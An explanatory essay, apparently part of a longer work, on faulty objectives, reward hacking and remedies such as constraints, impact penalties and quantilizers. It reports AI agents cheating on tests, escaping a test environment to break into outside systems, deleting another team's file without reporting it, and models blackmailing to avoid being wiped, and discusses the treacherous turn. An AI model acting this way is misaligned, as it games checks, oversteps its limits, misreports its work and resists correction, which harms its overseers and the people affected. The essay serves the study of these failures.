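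Training with a faulty objective can produce agents that exploit its faults. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models with reinforcement learning in four games that contained loopholes, including a misleading metric, a reward that the model could tamper with and a task in which the model graded itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. The habit may also spread to other situations. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously elsewhere. The faulty objective led to the original cheating, and the models generalised from that to the more serious misbehaviour.

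*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures cheating by altering coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass the tests, which means that any model that passes has cheated. Leading models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally did so more often.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked instead at its own cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. The rules limit what the agent may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to break those rules, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the computer it was running on. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives the rates for five models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6% and GPT-5.5 at 11.4%. Anthropic's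 Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI used another language model to detect the attempts and regards the figures as lower bounds.

When AISI asked the models about these attempts, the models did not reliably admit to them and described them as wrong less than half the time. METR's models had been more willing to disavow cheating. The difference may come from the models, the questions or the tasks, since an agent that is allowed to hack can more easily misunderstand the limits of its permission.

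Agents also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work.

- When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty.
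- Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.
- Most agents copied a cheat even if the record labelled it as rejected.
- On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The statement about visible tests is an obviously faulty objective, because it promises acceptance for something other than a correct solution. But its effects varied greatly with what an agent had seen before, so nobody could have predicted the amount of cheating from the objective alone.

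The widest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents based on each of 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

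| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA, and the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of intermediate files that several teams share. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and reported nothing. This resembles the case of the driverless car and the puddles, because the request for space did not mention the other team. Other scenarios involve tampering, so a model's overall rate combines cases of faulty objectives with cases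 where the model exploited weaknesses in the scoring.

### Does training ever satisfy the objective?

All these cases raise the question of whether a trained system is really optimising the objective that its developers wrote. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that it never fully does, however good the objective is. The paper calls the contrary belief the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and divides a trained system's shortfall from the best possible score into three parts:

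$$\text{shortfall} = \text{approximation error} + \text{estimation error} + \text{optimisation error}$$

Approximation error arises because a network of limited size cannot represent every possible decision rule. Estimation error arises because training uses a finite sample of situations, and optimisation error because training stops before it has found the best rule even for that sample. In practice none of these is zero. (The paper treats all three as non-negative, which is not quite right, since stopping early sometimes improves performance on new cases. But the total can't be negative, because nothing scores better than the best possible rule.)

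Estimation error changes what a system learns the most, because training on a finite sample effectively replaces the written objective with a different one. The paper's example is an image classifier that learns to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them, so it may fail when an insect appears against an unusual background. In an agent, the same process produces goal misgeneralisation. A deployed system can also change the situations it faces, as when a recommender's suggestions alter its users' tastes, so that even a perfect sample becomes outdated.

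The argument shows that a gap exists, but not that it matters. A trained thermostat that held a room at 18.49 °C instead of the optimal 18.50 °C would fail to satisfy its objective, but nobody would notice the difference. The gap could lead to the loss of control described in the paper only if it also grew large in situations that the system reaches and made the system's behavior harmful.

A controller's failure to fully optimize a faulty objective can protect people. This happened in Pan and colleagues' traffic study, where the small neural networks never found the trick of stopping on the slip road.

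### Does greater capability mean greater harm?

The evidence supports this claim best when the faulty objective stays fixed and the system gets better at optimising it. Even then, it is only a tendency. True reward fell as network size grew for five of Pan and colleagues' nine rewards, and two of those five drops are arguable. Because they chose the rewards themselves, "five out of nine" does not estimate how often real objectives would fail. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, heavy optimisation eventually reduced the gold reward, but this happened no sooner with a larger language model.

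The theorem on omitted attributes fits this pattern, since it is about where optimising a fixed proxy leads and does not involve intelligence.

Comparisons between commercial models don't isolate the effect of capability, because the models also differ in training, and their results conflict. *ImpossibleBench* found more cheating among stronger models. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that training techniques, including training against misbehaviour, have a large effect. In *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a test of five models in four scenarios, OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 cheated more than both its predecessor, Claude 3.5, and the later Claude Opus 4.

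Gray Swan's results contradict the simple claim that stronger models cheat more. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available and cheated least, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated far less than its Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most. Developers can evidently make a model both stronger and less likely to cheat on tasks like these.

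The kind of task may explain part of the conflict. On an ordinary task, a more capable agent has less need to cheat because it can do the work. On an impossible task, an honest agent always fails, and a weak agent may fail even if it tries to cheat. Stronger models could therefore cheat less on Gray Swan's scenarios and more on *ImpossibleBench* even if they are just as willing to break rules as weaker models. Testing this would require running the same models on possible and impossible versions of the same task.

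Capability also affects how much damage a single cheat can do. A configuration error made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The agent kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage, because AISI had secured those systems. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Weaker agents with the same inclination would probably have failed to get out. Gray Swan's percentage counts the runs in which an agent cheats, so if agents went from frequent small cheats to rare ones on this scale, the percentage would fall and the change would look like an improvement.

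## Would a capable system not know what was meant?

A common objection to Bostrom's examples is that a system capable of causing the harm he describes would know what people meant. An agent that can break out of a test environment must already know a good deal about people and their computers. To paralyse every face on Earth, a system would have to outwit doctors, governments and armies, which means predicting what people want and how they will react. It would therefore know that nobody who asked for smiles wanted frozen ones. On this view, a system that couldn't work that out couldn't overcome human resistance either.

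Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, traces the objection to a dispute between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard. Yudkowsky imagined a neural network that learns to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. An AI whose goal was to produce whatever the network classified as smiles might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, because the network could classify those as smiles too. Hibbard replied that this scenario assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

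Loosemore thought that all such stories assume a system that stores knowledge as explicit propositions and chooses actions by maximising expected utility. They also assume that the system treats its own conclusions as final, which he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Yet he argued that a superintelligence would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities contain errors and that it cuts its searches short to save computing time. If its programmers told it that its plan to put everyone on a dopamine drip came from a design error, it could not coherently reply "I don't care" while knowing that it was fallible. Loosemore expected it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself so that many weak constraints shape its motives together, as he believed they do in people. He added that people were existing examples of this kind of design, whereas no machine of the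 logical kind had reached human-level intelligence.

### Knowing the intent and acting on it

Bostrom, quoted in Danaher's commentary, answers that an AI whose goal is to make people happy may understand what its programmers intended but "will care about what we meant only instrumentally".

Loosemore conflates an agent's errors about the world with its designers' errors in choosing its goal. An agent that knows it is fallible has good reason to recheck its beliefs. But the programmers are protesting that they gave it the wrong goal, and the agent may fully agree. Their protest changes its plan only if its objective gives some weight to what they wanted.

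Hibbard's contradiction disappears for a similar reason. One part of Yudkowsky's AI makes plans and another scores them, so the planner can tell a smiley face from a person even if the network that supplies the score cannot. In the same way, an accurate thermometer in the cold study does not help if only the thermostat by the fireplace controls the heating.

Suppose an engineer gives the heated room's controller a flawless prediction of the temperature that the residents want. The running cost, $(x-20)^2 + 25u^2$, does not contain this prediction, so every heating plan has the same total cost as before. The same plan is therefore still optimal, and the room still settles near 18.5 °C.

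The prediction becomes useful to the controller once the residents can interfere. Suppose they read the thermometer at noon and will permanently unplug the heater if the room is below 20 °C. The running cost is 22.5 an hour at 18.5 °C, 25 at 20 °C, and 225 at 5 °C, the temperature the room would fall to without heating. If the controller's model includes the inspection, the optimal plan is to warm the room for noon and let it cool again afterwards. A controller that predicts the residents well passes every inspection, so the residents learn nothing from the inspections about the rest of the day.

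Bostrom calls the large-scale version of this a treacherous turn. The AI finds out what its programmers meant so that it can appear to care about it until they can no longer stop it. Danaher warns that the assumptions behind this idea have "significant epistemic costs". One is that if a trustworthy system and a treacherous one would both behave well, people cannot tell from good behaviour which they have.

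In 2013, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarized Bostrom's distinction as "the genie knows, but doesn't care." He also argued that programmers have to write the goal at the start, when neither they nor the machine can say exactly what a good goal would be. The machine may later understand this perfectly, but the original goal still determines what it does with that understanding. Telling it to become friendly once it is clever enough does not help, because somebody has to put "friendly" into code first.

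Loosemore has a stronger objection to another of Yudkowsky's examples, in which an AI contains checking code that maximises the programmers' satisfaction with its main code, and the AI satisfies the check by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why it did not consult them first. Rewiring scores very well if the check treats satisfaction as a quantity to maximise, but a check that forbids every action the programmers have not approved would rule out rewiring them without permission. Yudkowsky replies that people can get the checking code wrong too, which is true but doesn't show that they will.

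Loosemore's seven billion examples do not clearly support him either. A 2017 MIRI research agenda points out that people do not give up contraceptives when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. They understand the process that produced them but do not want to serve its purpose.

### Goals that a system has to learn

The heater's objective is a formula that somebody typed in. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that nobody could type in a goal of any real complexity. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or ones that snap at the first touch. It also leaves open whether something is still a paperclip once the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it. Since the designers can't settle every such question in advance, the machine would have to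 learn its final goal.

Learning a final goal is harder than it sounds, because learning requires a standard of correctness, and whatever standard the machine used would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He proposes letting the machine test possible goals for coherence with each other and with its beliefs, without treating any of them as beyond revision. People seem to do something similar when they work out what they really want.

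Petersen then argues that coherence leads to ethics. He returns to Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, in a version by the philosopher Sharon Street. Her character, Hortense, books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will cancel in horror, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. A coherent agent avoids such conflicts by planning in cooperation with its later selves. For software that can copy itself, no sharp line divides a later self from a descendant, and Petersen thinks no sharp line divides an earlier self from a predecessor either. The designers are among the machine's predecessors, so their intentions help determine its goal. The designers also have predecessors and conflicting aims, and a machine that looked for the most coherent combination of everybody's goals would be reasoning ethically.

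The step back to the designers looks like the weak one. An agent has a practical reason to keep its future selves in agreement with it, because they will either carry out its plans or spoil them, but designers who can no longer switch it off can do neither. Petersen also concedes that a ruler like Caligula could be perfectly coherent in pursuing the greatest possible suffering, and he relies on further beliefs about personal identity to rule this out. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. His argument combines five claims that he attributes to Bostrom with one of his own, and if the six were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 82% to give that figure. He makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify exactly, such as making copies of one precisely described piece of wire, and writes that if a superintelligence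 could run on such a goal, "we would still be in serious trouble".

Even so, Petersen identifies the condition under which understanding changes behaviour. He discusses a proposal, favoured by Bostrom, in which the machine has many candidate objectives instead of a fixed one. It gives each a probability of being right and chooses the plan with the highest average score. Suppose that paralysis produces 50 smiles for every smile that jokes produce, and that the machine considers two readings of its instructions.

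| Plan | Score if every smile counts | Score if only enjoyed smiles count |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysis | 50 | −100 |
| Jokes | 1 | 1 |

Paralysis has the higher average only if the machine gives the "every smile" reading a probability above about 67%. Suppose the probability starts at 90% and people then protest, which is 20 times as likely if only enjoyed smiles count. The probability falls to 31% and paralysis averages −53, so the machine tells jokes instead. With a fixed objective, the probability would stay at 100% whatever anyone said.

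The designers still have to write the rule for what counts as evidence about the right objective, and Petersen admits that how to do this is a mystery. If the rule counts every expression of approval as evidence, drugging people until they approve works as well as pleasing them.

### What language models changed

In 2023 GPT-4 was already following most everyday instructions as people meant them. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make MIRI more optimistic. He agreed that MIRI had never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values. His claim was about "value identification", producing an explicit function that scores outcomes about as an ordinary person would. A system that understands human values may not supply such a function, since it can lie or stay silent. But GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical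 questions, so developers could soon ask a model to rate outcomes and use its ratings as the function. Making an AI care about those ratings would remain a separate problem.

Barnett cited MIRI's own illustrations as evidence that it had expected both problems to be hard. In an essay by Yudkowsky, somebody wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used the flooding broom from "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a story Wiener had also used, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. The first difficulty Soares named was that the broom's objective left out other things its master cared about.

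Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict people's judgements. He argued that the complexity of wishes matters because designers have to get the wish into the system's preferences, not just its predictions. This is difficult even for a simple goal, and harder and more dangerous for a complicated one.

Others in the discussion disagreed about how much a good source of moral answers helps. One pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it makes AI safe. Another replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system and draw on everything the system knows. A further comment was that harmful goals are also easy to specify in a system with a rich model of the world, so the question is whether training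 can find the intended goal more easily than the others.

The historical record partly supports both sides. The broom in Soares's example fails because its objective is incomplete, as Barnett says. But MIRI's 2017 agenda, which Barnett also quotes, states that even if a system could figure out the intended goals, designers would still need to make it pursue them. Barnett also quotes an admission from MIRI's side that it had not foreseen AI becoming this skilled with language before matching people in general science.

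Barnett's conclusion about value identification goes further than his evidence. He defines the problem as finding a function that a machine can optimise safely, but his evidence is that GPT-4 showed good judgement about the cases people put to it. Gao and colleagues' experiments with learned judges suggest that an optimiser searching for the outcome GPT-4 rates highest would also select for outcomes that GPT-4 rates too highly by mistake. An ordinary person's moral judgement has never been tested by that kind of search either, so matching it, which is all Barnett thinks it reasonable to demand, would not show that the function is safe to optimise.

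In another post, *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett allowed that GPT-4 might merely predict human morality without caring about it, but he found it more plausible that its alignment had generalised well. He added that this does not immediately imply the same for AI smarter than people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones.

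### Can training make understanding count?

Some language models have stated the objection to an act and then gone ahead with it. METR's coding agents, which disavowed cheating when asked, are a mild case. Anthropic found a more serious one in fictional tests where an AI agent learns from a company's emails that the company plans to wipe it and that the man in charge of the wipe is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) gives an example of how models that chose blackmail often reasoned. The model observed that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but gave priority to its assigned goal of serving American interests, which it could not do once wiped.

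Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of chat. When the model was put in a dramatic scenario as an agent with tools, it seemed to fall back on what it had learned earlier about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this diagnosis is right, the failure is closer to goal misgeneralisation than to perverse instantiation.

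They then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three kinds of test: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals in dilemmas similar to the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar refusals with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
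| A larger set of these | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The result for advice is the most informative, because in those examples the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. Claude produced them by drafting answers and then rewriting each one to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

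The model that learned from advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests had not carried over in this way. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

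These experiments give Petersen some support, since examples that set out reasons worked much better than examples that showed only the right action. The rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways too, so the gain may not be entirely due to the reasons. The experiments do not support the idea that understanding is enough, because Claude could already explain what was wrong with blackmail but needed further training to act on that explanation. Knowledge and values also differed in other measurements. Reinforcement learning improved the models' recall of the constitution but not their answers to open-ended questions about values. Models also gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

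Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions their instructions did not allow.

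Both assessments can be right. Kutasov and colleagues found the same narrowness when they trained on cases like the test. Their successes came from particular methods, tested mostly on older and smaller models and largely in fictional scenarios. They do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards if training encourages it to. Lindsey's judgement is probably the better guide to what alignment training usually achieves, because it covers newer models and real incidents. However, it appears in a statement of research priorities and does not overturn the measured result that some training carries over to very different situations.

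The objection therefore works against the literal-minded genie, at least where a system learns its goals from language and human judgement. A current language model asked to make people smile will probably tell jokes. The objection fails for a machine that optimises a fixed formula, however much information about people it has, and for the model that threatened Kyle. A fuller explanation helps a system that has misread a request, but this model had already written down what was wrong with its plan.

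## What can a designer do, and what does each remedy cost?

Training on reasons can help a language model act on what it understands, but the heater's controller can't be trained, so its designer has to change the specification or limit how hard the controller optimises it. A terminal cost or loop transfer recovery can address a fault the designer has already recognised, but it is harder to protect things the designer never thought to mention.

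### Hard constraints

A hard constraint forbids an outcome no matter how much it would improve the objective. Suppose the designer of the heated room replaces the discomfort penalty with a constraint that the temperature must stay between 20 and 24 °C, and minimizes only energy use. When it is 5 °C outside, each extra degree indoors takes another 0.067 kW. The plan that uses the least energy therefore holds the room at exactly 20 °C, using 1 kW, and any disturbance that cools the room violates the constraint.

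This is usual, because a constraint that changes the best plan normally leaves it right on the limit. Engineers respond by adding a back-off, a margin between the limit they care about and the one they give the optimiser. Its size depends on the disturbances. In the table, the temperature is assumed to vary around its target because of draughts and opened doors, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C.

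| Target | Time spent below 20 °C | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|
| 20.0 °C | 50% | 0 |
| 20.5 °C | 16% | 3.3% |
| 21.0 °C | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 21.5 °C | 0.13% | 10% |

If the disturbance has a known worst case, a back-off can guarantee that the limit is kept. For example, the air outside may cool from 5 to −5 °C. At a fixed power, the room would eventually cool by 10 °C as well, and a 10 °C margin doesn't fit into a 4 °C band. If the controller adds 0.6 kW for every degree below its target, the room cools by only 1 °C, so a target of 21 °C is enough. Good feedback therefore lets the designer keep the limit with a much smaller margin.

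The guarantee holds only under the designer's assumptions. When it is −15 °C outside, the 2 kW heater can keep the room no warmer than 15 °C, and no plan meets the hard limit. To prepare for this, engineers often replace the limit with a steep penalty, so that the controller breaks it by as little as possible.

Engineers have long used constraints at scale. Model predictive control, which Skogestad found in use almost everywhere, is popular partly because it handles constraints explicitly.

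An AI system can keep to a constraint only as well as it can predict which actions would break it. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot arm controlled by a current policy network. At each decision, the network proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, a checking program simulated the result of each, and a selection rule picked one. The researchers deliberately added errors to the checker, such as noise of about 10 cm in object positions.

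One rule discarded every sequence that the checker predicted would break a safety limit, then picked the one that made the most progress. With noisy positions, this rule chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions when it had 5 candidates to choose from, and in 161 of the same decisions when it had 75. A wider search finds more actions that look safe and score well only because the checker is wrong about them. The rule had no back-off, which is a required margin of predicted clearance from obstacles. Adding one might have caught some of these unsafe actions, but it would also have rejected some good ones.

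*IR³* (2026) describes a way to constrain language model training. The method splits a learned reward into a clean part and a part that comes from reward hacking, and limits the average of the second part. A penalty on hacking rises when the average exceeds the limit and falls when it does not. Like the temperature limit, this constraint covers only what the designers have identified.

### Harms that nobody listed

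A designer cannot write a constraint against a harm that nobody has thought of. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* that listing every side effect at design time is practically impossible, because agents work in varied settings and users differ in what they tolerate. Their example is a robot that pushes a box across a room as fast as possible and dirties a rug that its model treats as ordinary floor.

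They propose that the robot learn about such harms after deployment. It collects feedback, for instance when a person objects to the dirty rug. From this it learns a penalty that also covers similar situations, and then it makes a new plan. A slack parameter limits how much worse the robot may do at its original task to avoid the harm. If the fastest route takes 10 minutes and the slack is 10%, the robot will take an 11-minute route around the rug. If the only clean route takes 100 minutes, it will dirty the rug, which the user may well prefer to the delay.

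The user can also move the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping, and it can remove side effects that the robot cannot avoid. Companies already adapt buildings to robots for other reasons. Amazon, for example, covered warehouse skylights to reduce glare.

Both methods are useful only against harms that people can tolerate while the system or its users learn about them, not against harms that must never happen.

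### Penalising side effects in general

An impact penalty discourages large effects of any kind, so the designer does not need to list them. The best-known version is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue them:

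$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $R$ is the original reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. $Q_i$ is the total discounted reward the agent could still collect by pursuing auxiliary goal $i$ from then on. The designer chooses $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty.

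Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent waits. Pushing a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out, reduces one of them to 4. The fraction is 6/20, so with $\lambda = 0.67$ the push reduces the agent's reward by 0.2. Random goals can help because an action that destroys options tends to obstruct many goals at once, probably including the one the designer failed to write down.

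Turner and colleagues tried the penalty on five small grid worlds with 30 random auxiliary goals, although five goals were enough. One version measured an action's effect after a single step, while another used a perfect model to predict the effect nine steps ahead.

| What the agent should not do | No penalty | Penalty, one step | Penalty, nine steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| wedge a crate in a corner | fails | passes | passes |
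| bump into a person | fails | passes | passes |
| disable its off-switch | fails | fails | passes |
| rescue a vase, then put it back to be destroyed | passes | passes | passes |
| block a pallet that is already on its way | passes | passes | passes |

The failure in the third row comes from delayed effects. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is running, with a discount factor of 0.996. Under this goal, disabling the switch has a value of 250, and waiting one step has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The one-step penalty therefore measures a change of only 1, although the difference between running and being shut down is about 250.

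Other loopholes depend on what the penalty compares the action with and which changes it counts. If it compares the action with a world in which the agent never acted, an agent that has earned its reward for saving a vase has a reason to put the vase back on the conveyor belt, where it will break as it would have without the agent. If it compares the action with the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop changes it didn't cause, such as the arrival of the pallet. If it counts only losses of ability, the agent receives no penalty for avoiding shutdown. The formula avoids these three problems by comparing each action with inaction at that moment and by counting gains as well as losses.

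Too strong a penalty can keep an agent from finishing its task. In these grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and with it every auxiliary goal, so the agent's reward for finishing was $1-\lambda$, and it never finished when $\lambda$ was above 1.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a grid game with billions of possible states, and used a single auxiliary goal generated by a neural network. The agent earned reward for building or removing patterns of cells, and the side effect was damage to green cells, which did not affect its reward.

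| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| build patterns (easy) | 28% | higher |
| build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| build patterns, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The agent gave up very little reward for these useful reductions, but a lot of damage remained. With a much larger $\lambda$, the agent stopped moving entirely. The penalty also applies to what the agent has learned, so the agent can still do expensive damage during training.

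Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed why such a penalty could work by considering a robot that keeps every unlisted attribute exactly constant. If its proxy also ranks the listed attributes as people would in that situation, every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. In the three-goods example, a robot that starts from 1, 3 and 8 units and may not touch the third good moves to 2, 2 and 8. True utility rises from 3.18 to 3.47, but the robot cannot reach the best division, which has a utility of 4.16. Such a penalty is hard to design because it must hold constant a large set of things that nobody has named. General penalties on change are meant to approximate this, but as Saisubramanian and colleagues point out, they may also discourage good side effects.

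A 2026 descendant of the method works with current language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker models that act as overseers. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for an action and their scores for a safe default. The strength of the penalty changes after every step:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

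where $\ell_t$ is the harm just observed, on a scale from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the harm rate that the designer will accept, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a full violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so nine clean steps cancel one violation. Adding up the changes over $T$ steps gives

$$\text{average harm} = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\eta\,T}$$

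If the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the default, a large enough $\lambda$ makes the agent always choose the default, which does no harm. This limits how large $\lambda$ can be, so the last term shrinks towards zero or below as $T$ grows.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure with ethical choices while five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

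| Rule | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| always take the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| no oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The method also kept violations close to their targets in a coding test. In the game, accepting 15% did not measurably reduce reward, while aiming for 5% reduced it by about a quarter. But the method needs a safe default and a reliable report of harm after each step. In the game, another copy of Sonnet 4.5 provided this report. The method also controls a long-run rate, so an agent that caused a catastrophe once in a million steps could easily meet a 5% target. Overman and Bayati note that this makes the method less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

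Impact penalties of this kind are still research methods, with nothing like the industrial record of constraints.

### Optimising less

Heavy optimisation drives omitted quantities to extremes, so a designer can also ask for a good action instead of the best one. Jessica Taylor of MIRI worked out a precise version, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those that people normally take. It ranks them by the written objective and picks at random from the best fraction $q$, such as the top 1%. With $q = 100\%$ it imitates the trusted distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the trusted actions.

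Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the trusted distribution. The quantilizer drops all but a fraction $q$ of that distribution and scales up the rest to make the probabilities add to 1, so it never takes any action with a probability above $D(a)/q$. If $c(a)$ is the harm that action $a$ does, and harm is never negative, then

$$\text{expected harm} \le \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected harm of the trusted distribution}$$

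A designer can use a quantilizer without knowing what the harm is. Suppose one in a billion trusted actions is disastrous. A maximiser is certain to take a disastrous action if it scores highest, but a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ takes one with a probability of at most one in ten million. The table assumes that the scores of the trusted actions are normally distributed.

| Fraction $q$ | Average score, in standard deviations above the trusted average | Highest possible chance of disaster |
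|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 in a billion |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in a million |
| one in a million | 4.9 | 1 in a thousand |

Each tenfold cut in $q$ multiplies the possible risk by ten and adds less to the score than the one before.

The bound is useless if the trusted actions are not safe enough. If 1% of them are disastrous and the objective ranks those highest, a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ takes a disastrous action every time, as the bound allows. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Ordinary actions may also do a lot of harm and an equal amount of good, and a quantilizer can multiply the harm without keeping the good that offset it.

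Repeated decisions can also weaken the bound. If harm adds up over many decisions, the factor stays at 100. But if the harm comes from a particular combination of actions, two decisions can raise its probability by a factor of 10,000 and ten decisions by $10^{20}$. An agent that makes thousands of small choices, such as a trading program, could therefore cause a disaster through steps that are each ordinary.

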